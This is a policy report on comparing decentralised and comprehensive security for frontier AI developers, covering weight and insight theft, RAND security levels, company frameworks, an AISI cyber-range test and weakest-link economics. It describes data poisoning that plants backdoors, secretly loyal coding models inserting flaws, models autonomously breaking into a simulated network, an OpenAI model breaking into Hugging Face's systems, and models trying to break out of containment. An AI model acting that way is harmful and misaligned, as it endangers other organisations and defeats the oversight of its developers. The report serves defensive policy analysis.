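# Comprehensive and decentralised approaches to AI security

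## What is being protected, and what do "comprehensive" and "decentralised" mean?

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the know-how behind them, from theft, tampering and sabotage. The most capable systems come from a handful of companies, known as frontier developers. Under the current, decentralised approach, each company largely decides for itself how much to spend on protection. Under a comprehensive approach, one coordinated programme would set the level of security for every frontier developer, help the companies reach it and test whether they had. Which approach suits AI depends partly on what an attacker could take and what they could do with it.

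### What a thief gains from model weights

Most work on the subject has focused on a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that the weights represent the model's knowledge. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and give users only the answers, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, so no one needs to steal them.

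RAND (2024), a US research organisation, focused on weights because they combine the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the research and development that weights now represent in the billions. A thief avoids paying for any of this and, according to RAND, needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. In 2024, that computing power cost less than half a US cent for about 750 words of text.

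Weights can therefore be worth more than the machines that hold them. Anyone with money can buy or rent chips, and a thief who steals a server gains only one machine. The weights of a frontier model are a file terabytes in size, and a thief can run copies on as many suitable machines as they can find. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising how weights are laid out in a chip's memory, points out that for many providers the model is the entire product. A competitor with a copy could sell the same service at almost no extra cost.

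A thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and ban accounts. Someone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that this person would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that now push companies to be careful.

It is debatable how much stolen model weights are worth. The security researcher Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a thief could make much money from them, because a state such as Russia lacks the data centres to undercut OpenAI's prices, and few buyers would pay $100 million for a model that free open-weight ones will match within months. Weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. Banerjee sees more value in models that a company uses internally and has not released.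 If such a model made the company's own AI research five times faster, a country that was behind could steal it and speed up its own research by as much. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, reason similarly and treat a company close to automating its own research as the main candidate for the strongest protection.

### Theft, secret modification and sabotage

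Theft is only one thing an attacker might attempt. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the asset), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (it works when needed). Theft of model weights is a failure of confidentiality. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies all three ideas to AI.

Secret modification is a failure of integrity. The attacker leaves the model in place, apparently working, but changes how it behaves. A backdoor is a change that lies dormant until the model encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a secret loyalty would advance the attacker's interests wherever it ran, without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts subtle flaws only when it recognises American software, so that one compromised model weakens banks, contractors and government agencies at once.

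Sabotage, in the ordinary sense, stops the work: an attacker floods a data centre with traffic or wrecks its equipment. (Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" more narrowly, for poisoning that makes a model less capable.)

These harms call for different defences. A thief has to copy a very large file out of the developer's systems, while an attacker who wants to alter a model may only need to get something small in. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A developer could secure its weights perfectly and still be exposed to this, because much training text comes from the public internet. Commercial incentives also differ between the harms. Outages cost companies revenue immediately, so they work to prevent them without prompting.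 Banerjee and Aarne find much less investment in integrity, and no framework for it comparable to RAND's framework for weight theft.

### Why insights are harder to contain

The other main asset is algorithmic insights, the term *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses for the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Examples include ways of cleaning training data and methods for turning a raw model into a useful assistant. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

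A developer can keep weights on a few servers, ban them from laptops and limit how fast data leaves the network, and few people need to read the full weights file. Insights are harder to restrict because they are spread across code, slides, chat messages and staff's memories, and many employees need them to do their jobs. They can also be very small. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

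Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an attacker might obtain insights. Six are specific to insights, among them drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The workshop's experts worried most about human sources, which technical controls alone cannot deal with. The main remedy is to divide knowledge into compartments so that no insider holds all of it. This makes research harder, because researchers in the field often make progress by combining ideas from several areas.

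Stolen weights give a thief a working model straight away, while stolen insights help the thief build models, possibly for several generations. Insights are useful only to someone who has chips, data and skilled engineers, or who can sell them to someone who does. Stealing insights is therefore mainly a way for rival developers and well-resourced states to catch up, whereas even a much smaller group could use stolen weights.

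### Securing AI and preventing its misuse

Gekker and colleagues use "AI security" more broadly, to include whether models make cyberattacks easier and the use of AI to defend other computer systems. The choice between comprehensive and decentralised security is about protecting the AI itself. A developer can do well at preventing misuse but badly at protecting its AI. For example, its model might refuse every dangerous request while the weights are stored on a poorly guarded server.

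Government measures with "security" in the title do not always concern that server. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes US Executive Order 14409, which establishes a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. Such an assessment measures what a model could do to other people's computers, not how well the developer guards the model.

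The two subjects overlap. Theft leads to misuse because the thief can remove the model's safeguards. Distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers, falls between the two subjects because it copies abilities without taking the weights and may require only ordinary customer access. RAND counts distillation as a way of stealing a model, although it leaves the general misuse of legitimate access out of scope.

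### Attackers and security levels

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class each should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
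| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

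Insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, fit the SL3 row awkwardly because they have far less money than a criminal syndicate but already have access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same attackers for a parallel scale that covers insights.

RAND is less confident about the higher security levels in the table. It says an SL3 system can "likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim to stop most of them. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Current best practice still falls short of SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report in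 which two people familiar with security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three.

A security level describes the whole defence. RAND identified 38 attack vectors (distinct techniques for getting at the weights) and warned that money spent against one kind of attack does not make up for neglecting another. For example, excellent software will not stop an engineer who has taken a bribe. RAND's model defences also have more independent layers at higher levels, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

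The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A statement that a developer has reached SL4 is therefore an informed judgement rather than a measured result like that of a crash test.

### Five degrees of coordination

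We can divide arrangements for reaching these levels into five degrees, based on how much the developers do together and who makes the decisions.

At the lowest degree, each developer acts alone, choosing which attackers to worry about, paying for the defences and judging the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a security standard whose scope Anthropic set itself. The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes using broad, untargeted techniques, but not states that devise new attacks for a particular target. RAND accepts that companies have good reasons for settling such matters privately, but notes that one security team's peculiar views could have consequences well beyond the company.

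With voluntary sharing, companies exchange warnings and methods or write common standards, but remain free to ignore them. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre, set up through the US Department of Homeland Security, where developers and security agencies would share intelligence about threats. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, already brings together engineers from AI companies and data centres with government specialists. It published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, and it aims for developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to, though no rule requires them to do so.

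A legal minimum standard removes that freedom. Legislators might, for example, require SL3 for the weights of any model above a certain capability and have an outside body check compliance. Companies would still design and pay for their own defences, and could exceed the minimum. Unlike a voluntary scheme, the standard would also bind reluctant companies.

The state can also supply security directly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has published a detailed plan in which US intelligence agencies would mount mock attacks every quarter, using physical break-ins and software flaws unknown to the public. Other agencies would help screen staff, and companies would receive classified warnings. The government would own data centres built to SL5, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and run them with private firms. IFP leaves open whether the state should require companies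 to use all this, pay them to, or only offer it.

The last arrangement is a single project, in which only one organisation in a country or alliance trains frontier models. People disagree about whether that would be safer, but that is a separate question.

A comprehensive programme combines a legal minimum with state support and testing, and applies both to every frontier developer. It does not have to be a single project, though people often confuse the two because both give government a large role. The number of organisations that train frontier models is a separate question from the number of bodies that set and check their security. Under IFP's plan, competing companies could share the same government testers and secure buildings. A single project might have no outside tester, and would then check its own security much as separate companies do now. An objection to merging the developers,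 such as that it would end competition, is therefore not an objection to a common standard, and evidence for a common standard does not support a merger.

### What counts as a gap

The usual criticism of decentralised security is that it leaves gaps. A gap here means an asset, route of attack or organisation that no one is responsible for securing to the needed level. An unpatched server at a company with a competent security team is a weakness rather than a gap, because someone is responsible for fixing it.

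A gap can be an asset, such as a developer's insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level four and its insights at level two. If level two turns out to be too low, nobody outside the company has a duty to raise it. A gap can also be a route, such as chips. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell processors rely on a neighbouring chip to keep their memory isolated, and that commercial processors are not designed to resist physical attack. A developer cannot redesign the processor, and the manufacturer has not promised to defend it against such an attack. Organisations can be gaps too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had made no public security commitments. There are also gaps in government. According to Gekker and colleagues, no US office is in charge of working out how to deter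 other states from stealing or sabotaging AI.

The "needed level" in the definition is hard to determine. RAND's scale matches defences to attackers, but RAND did not say which attackers a given model ought to withstand, and people who disagree about the dangers of AI will disagree about that too. Under a decentralised approach, each company decides for its own models, so one may choose badly while another chooses well. A comprehensive programme sets one minimum for all of them, and if it is too low, every developer that does no more than the minimum is exposed to the same attackers.

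## How secure are frontier developers now, and how much do they differ?

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the protections it will add when a model has one of them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The frameworks are the main public evidence of how well each company intends to guard its models, and they differ widely.

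### What six developers promise

The table compares six developers. Anthropic's commitments come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, and OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe frameworks that those companies published in 2025 and may have revised since. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published no comparable framework by late 2025.

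| Developer | Capability that triggers stronger security | Security promised | Who checks | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3, the company's own standard, aimed at most attackers but not at sophisticated insiders | The chief executive and a designated officer decide; an outside reviewer looks at procedure about once a year | In February 2026, SL4 became a recommendation to the whole industry |
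| OpenAI | "High" capability, before release; "Critical" capability, during development too | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no RAND level | An internal group recommends, executives decide, a board committee oversees | Stricter controls for one model in August 2026; a rewrite of the framework began |
| Google DeepMind | Help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks; speeding up or automating AI research | SL2 for weapons and cyberattacks, SL3 or SL4 for AI research | Google's internal councils | In February 2025, the company first matched levels to particular capabilities |
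| Meta | Significant help towards a catastrophic attack | Access for a small team only, with unspecified protection against hacking | Meta's senior managers | Not established |
| xAI | None; one standard covers its models generally | Enough to stop theft by a motivated attacker without state backing | xAI | A final version replaced a draft in August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | None published | None published | Nobody outside the company | Not applicable |

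Developers differ in how they would secure a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind would aim for SL2, which is meant to stop only opportunistic attempts. Anthropic's ASL-3 is also meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, and xAI claims protection against anyone who lacks a state's help. OpenAI promises to make the risk small enough, but doesn't say which attackers it would stop. DeepSeek releases its main models' weights, so it needs security mainly to prevent tampering before release and to protect unreleased models and insights.

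The companies are more alike in how they check themselves, because each makes the final judgement about its own security. Anthropic has gone further than most in inviting outside review, but it is required to get one for its risk report only when a model could automate AI research and the company has also cut important information from the public version. A trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review at other times. The yearly outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether its defences work.

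### How Anthropic's promises changed

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state had recruited or coerced, according to its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic brought ASL-3 into force for the first time eight days after this change.

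Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its security fell behind its models. The new version drops that commitment and includes SL4 only among its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends roughly that level once a model could stand in for the rare specialists needed to design a new biological weapon, or could replace all of the company's own researchers at a competitive cost.

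Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if it stopped to build defences while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if competitors did not match them. The old policy started from a high level of protection that Anthropic could lower, whereas the new one starts from a lower level that Anthropic will raise if other companies raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not reduce the protections it already had.

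Anthropic, a leading developer, has stated publicly that competition prevents it from committing to the level of security it thinks its industry needs. This matters for the choice between decentralised and comprehensive security. The statement is also convenient for Anthropic, since it excuses the company from an expensive promise. Williams and Freund add that if a company believes competition limits its security, it ought to press harder for regulation.

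Anthropic (2026) also publishes a roadmap of non-binding goals. It aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027, reasoning that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link". However, the company thinks its AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and this is one of the capabilities for which it recommends SL4. Its main security deadline may therefore fall after the capability arrives.

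The roadmap also shows that the strongest measures are hard to implement. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which have no outside connection, would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to test how much isolation would slow its researchers, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had given physical security less attention in that project, but added data centre security to its wider goals.

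### Does the Institute for Progress's criticism still hold?

In 2025, IFP argued that leading developers did not plan to secure their systems robustly, citing Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It said that Google DeepMind promised only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

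IFP's objection to Google DeepMind still applied to the framework that the company published in September 2025, which kept SL2 for models that could help a terrorist. But IFP left out that the same plan went beyond SL2, recommending SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that automate it. The company evidently sees theft of a model that could do research as more dangerous than theft of one that could help a terrorist, though one can disagree with that ranking.

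In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. The company defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's response included encrypting and better protecting the model's weights, isolating test environments and restricting access to networks and tools.

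OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks over cyber risks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. It also halted a significant number of other workloads until staff could move them to more secure systems. Monitoring models increased the computing power needed to run them by an estimated 20%. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described frontier training with no live internet access, in which teams of the company's strongest models continually tried to break out.

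OpenAI introduced many of these measures after one of its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They are meant largely to contain its models, which is a different purpose from the one IFP had in mind, but some also help protect against theft. For example, a remote attacker will struggle to copy weights from a cluster of computers with no internet connection, though isolation does much less against insiders.

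IFP's criticism of OpenAI therefore still holds, but more narrowly. The company now has concrete measures, but its *Preparedness Framework* does not state which attackers those measures should stop. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had asked OpenAI to specify this. OpenAI may yet do so, since The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the document.

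### Outside estimates of actual security

Developers' actual security may be higher or lower than they promise, and few people outside the companies have tried to estimate it. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights given on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, while some others were at a much lower level. She also said that researchers at some developers still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops.

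Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to the companies' security staff, so her view is better informed than most, but it is still one expert's guess. She said that nobody states these levels publicly, and she did not give a figure for each company or explain how she reached her estimate. Her estimate is also eighteen months old, and developers have since changed their defences and their models.

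Two other pieces of evidence are consistent with hers. Sources for the 2026 Financial Times report placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found security uneven across the industry, with some developers making no public commitments. Together these suggest that the leading companies can resist ordinary criminals but not a determined state, and that the gap between the best and worst companies is large. The evidence is too thin to rank the companies, because the newspaper's sources were anonymous and a company that publishes nothing may still have good defences.

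### Why published promises cannot settle the matter

The companies' terms do not convert into one another, so placing them on a single scale would be mostly guesswork. ASL-3 covers some of the attackers in RAND's third class, such as criminal groups, but excludes the sophisticated insiders that RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" describe how dangerous a model is and do not correspond to fixed levels of protection.

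Even a promise in RAND's terms would only describe an aim. Google DeepMind recommends SL2, the lowest level in the table, for its weapons threshold, but Thiergart said most people regard Google as a leader in security, so its actual defences may be far stronger. Another company might promise SL4 and fail to notice that a contractor's account has access to everything.

Outsiders would need evidence of how the defences performed. AI Lab Watch suggested that OpenAI publish the results of mock attacks, or at least state that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. It also noted that OpenAI had previously declined to share its security incidents. Without such disclosure, a lack of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence of good security, since a company may not report a theft or even know about it.

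Developers have a good reason to keep some of this private. Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap so that attackers do not learn too much about its protections. A list of successful mock attacks would be useful to a thief, at least until the company had fixed the flaws. However, the same secrecy also hides poor defences. An independent tester with confidential access could assess a company's defences without publishing the details, but none of the frameworks in the table requires such a tester to check regularly whether the company's security works and report the result.

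### Do the levels still hold when AI does the hacking?

RAND assumes human attackers in its levels. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that casts doubt on that assumption. AISI had AI models try to break into Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

The institute built the network over five months with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, the network contained no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that each model had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without login details or human help.

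| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model first completed an easier, weakly defended network only in April, when AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

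Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public versions. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders or responding to them. One standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The institute also set up the network incorrectly, which let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

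The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could get past a good security team. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The institute regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might make them more effective.

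Even with these reservations, the costs fit badly with RAND's table. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, less than a fifth of the $1,000 that RAND allowed an amateur, and the $10,000 for a professional hacker would pay for about 59 such runs. The test undermines the assumption that an attacker who wants more skill must hire more skilled people. It does not show that an amateur could now defeat an SL3 system, because nobody has graded Zero Energy on RAND's scale and the $168 covers only the cost of running the model. An attacker would also need a version without safeguards, a way into the network and some means of avoiding detection.

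The levels remain usable if we treat them as amounts of skilled effort, whether from people or models. An SL3 system should withstand what ten experienced professionals could do in several months, even if one person with a model can do much of that work in days. The labels for the attackers are less reliable. A criminal with little money might now attempt a network attack that once took a well-funded group, although models do not help nearly as much with bribing an engineer or entering a building. The same promise to stop "non-state" attackers therefore becomes harder to keep as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in its roadmap, saying that it can maintain its protections but cannot guarantee how well they will work against future attackers.

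How soon this matters depends on who can get an unrestricted model. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach this level of hacking ability during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models from China, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that this estimate did not show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability. Anyone who stole the weights of a model like Astra would not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, and could use the stolen model to attack another developer.

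Thiergart argued in 2025 that developers should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat, since a model that does research inside the company already has access to its systems. The setup error in the UK test makes the test more relevant to this threat, because the models began with access to internal systems, much as a developer's own model would. Anthropic and OpenAI now use AI to monitor activity on their networks, including that of other models. This gives defenders some of the advantage that AI gives attackers, but neither company has published a test of its monitoring against an attacker as capable as Astra. Haigh advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, which would include Thiergart's estimate and RAND's table.

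## Why might the least secure developer matter most?

Differences in security between frontier developers matter to others because a theft can hurt more than the company that suffers it. A thief who wants a dangerous model needs only one, and may not care which developer it comes from. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, in which the least protected member determines how safe the group is.

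### The chance of at least one theft

Suppose that developer i has a probability pᵢ of losing its weights to a thief in a given year, so that it gets through the year safely with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the thefts are independent, meaning that a theft at one company makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely, we can multiply these figures to find the chance that every developer is safe. The chance of at least one theft is what remains:

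P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The table applies this to five developers, with percentages chosen only for illustration.

| Yearly risk at each developer | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| All five at 5% | 22.6% |
| Four at 5%, one at 30% | 43.0% |
| Four at 2.5%, one at 30% | 36.7% |
| Four at zero, one at 30% | 30.0% |

One weak developer nearly doubles the total risk of a theft. If the other four halve their risk, the total falls by only about 6 percentage points, but if the weak developer reduces its risk to the same level as the others, the total falls by about 20. Even if the other four had perfect security, there would still be a 30% chance of a theft.

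The stronger developers still matter, since cutting the risk at one of them by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.6 points, compared with about 0.8 for the same cut at the weak developer. The weak developer matters most mainly because it has much more risk to remove. That risk is probably also easier to remove, since a company with poor security can begin with ordinary measures that its competitors already use.

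The risk also grows with the number of developers. With ten developers at 5% each, the chance of at least one theft is 40.1%, almost as high as with five developers when one of them is weak. The risk builds up over time too. If five developers stay at 5% a year, the chance of at least one theft within five years is 72%.

### Weakest links and best shots

The formula shows why a developer with weak security is a problem for everyone, but not why a company would choose weak security. Economists analyse such choices using the idea of a public good, something that benefits a whole group whether or not each member helped to pay for it. Members are tempted to free-ride, leaving others to pay.

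The standard analysis assumed that everyone's contributions add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities: a weakest-link good, where the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, and a best-shot good, where it gets as much as its largest contributor provides. A city's defence, for example, may depend on the builders' combined work, on the height of the wall's lowest point, or, if the city has several walls, on the best one alone.

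Hirshleifer found that underprovision is less severe for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods, and more severe for best-shot goods. Members of a group cannot free-ride on a weakest-link good, because no one else's effort makes up for their own shortfall. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the same pattern among real participants. So a weakest-link problem does not by itself give companies a reason to neglect security.

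*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) shows that problems arise when members differ. In its model, each member chooses an effort x, which costs c per unit, and receives a value v if the system works. The probability P that it works depends on the smallest effort anyone makes. A member therefore raises its effort until one more unit would add less value than it costs, where v × P′(x) = c (P′ is the increase in P from a little more effort). A member with high costs, or with little to lose, stops early. The others gain nothing by going further, so the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everybody.

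Suppose that five companies each value a working system at 1 and that the chance of failure is e⁻ˣ, where x is effort. Each company stops adding effort when the chance of failure equals its own unit cost of effort. Four companies have a cost of 0.1 and would each accept a 10% chance of failure. The fifth has a cost of 0.3 and accepts 30%, so all five face a 30% chance. The best level of effort for the group depends on the average cost, 0.14, and would leave a 14% chance of failure. The four low-cost companies would gain enough from this improvement to pay the fifth company's extra costs and still be better off.

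If all five had the same costs, they could reach the best level for the group without outside help. Varian also found that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more members with varying costs join, because each newcomer might have the highest costs.

Each member's effort also depends on what it expects from the others, because nobody gains by exceeding the rest. Any common level of effort can therefore persist, from zero up to the level that the least willing member prefers. Each of these levels is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member can do better by changing only its own choice. Varian expected groups to settle on the highest such level, because every member prefers it, and found that they always would if members moved in turn and could see what the others had done. AI developers cannot see each other's defences in this way. Barbieri and Malueg found in *Voluntary Provision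 of Public Goods with Private Information* that even the best equilibrium is inefficient when participants know only their own costs.

Three leading developers have written something like this matching into their policies. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risks. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism. Anthropic has promised to strengthen its protections if its competitors do, but warns that it will often lack the information to know when that promise applies.

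Matching can raise or lower standards. If two companies both followed Google's rule, they could satisfy it with any level of security, as long as both had the same level.

### When harm passes from one company to another

In Varian's model, everyone depends on a single system. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied companies that each have their own losses, some of which begin elsewhere. Their main example is an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but not bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta, which reached the aircraft in London by way of Frankfurt. In AI, a thief could take a model from one developer and use it to break into another. (Harm has already passed between organisations in other ways, and those incidents have their own lessons.)

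In the two-company version, protection costs c. An unprotected company has a probability p of suffering a loss L that starts on its own premises, and protection removes that risk entirely. It does nothing about harm that arrives from an unprotected neighbour, which happens with probability q. A company that suffers both kinds of harm loses no more than if it had suffered one. Let L = 100, p = 0.1, q = 0.4 and c = 8. The expected costs are then:

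| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | A pays 8, B pays 8 | A pays 48, B pays 10 |
| A does not invest | A pays 10, B pays 48 | A pays 46, B pays 46 |

If B invests in protection, A does too, because protection costs 8 and going without it carries an expected loss of 10. If B does not invest, A faces an expected loss of 40 from B whatever it does. A's total would then be 48 with protection and 46 without it, so A does not invest. B reasons in the same way, so both companies may invest or neither may. Each company's expected cost is nearly six times as high if neither invests (46 rather than 8).

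B's weakness makes A's protection less valuable because A may suffer the loss anyway. Stopping an attack on its own premises helps A only in the 60% of cases in which nothing arrives from B. The benefit of investing is therefore p(1 − q)L, or 6, when B is unprotected and pL, or 10, when B is protected. These two figures determine what the companies do at other prices:

| Cost of protection | What the companies do |
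|---|---|
| Below 6 | Each invests, whatever the other does |
| 6 to 10 | Both invest or neither does |
| 10 to 46 | Neither invests, though both would be better off if both did |
| Above 46 | Neither invests, and investing would not pay even if both did |

Between 6 and 10, a company will invest if it is confident that the other will too. Between 10 and 46, that confidence makes no difference, because a company saves money by staying unprotected even when the other is protected. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company's best choice leaves both worse off than if both invested.

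A q of 0.4 is probably too high for theft between AI developers. That value suits airlines, where a bomb can start with one company and explode only on another's aircraft. If harm reaches A only after someone has broken into B, q cannot exceed the probability of the break-in, which is 0.1. With q at 0.1, the range in which expectations decide the outcome shrinks from 6–10 to 9–10, which removes most of the effect.

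It returns when more organisations are connected. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, an intruder in any unprotected machine can reach all the others, so the lower limit becomes p(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹L for n members. With q at 0.1, the limit is about 6.6 for five members and 1.4 for twenty, and it approaches zero as the network grows. There are few frontier developers, but the network is much larger if we count the cloud companies, software suppliers and contractors with access to their systems.

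### What a mandate or a subsidy changes

If protection costs 8, a rule that both companies must invest cuts each one's expected cost from 46 to 8. Neither would want to stop investing afterwards, so the rule would need little enforcement. If protection costs 20, the rule still leaves both companies much better off, but a regulator would have to keep checking compliance, because each company could save 10 by quietly dropping its protection while the other kept paying.

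A subsidy must bring the cost of protection below 6 to make a company invest whatever its neighbour does. The government therefore has to pay slightly more than 2 when protection costs 8, and more than 14 when it costs 20. A fine of the same size on unprotected companies has the same effect, and nobody has to pay it if it works.

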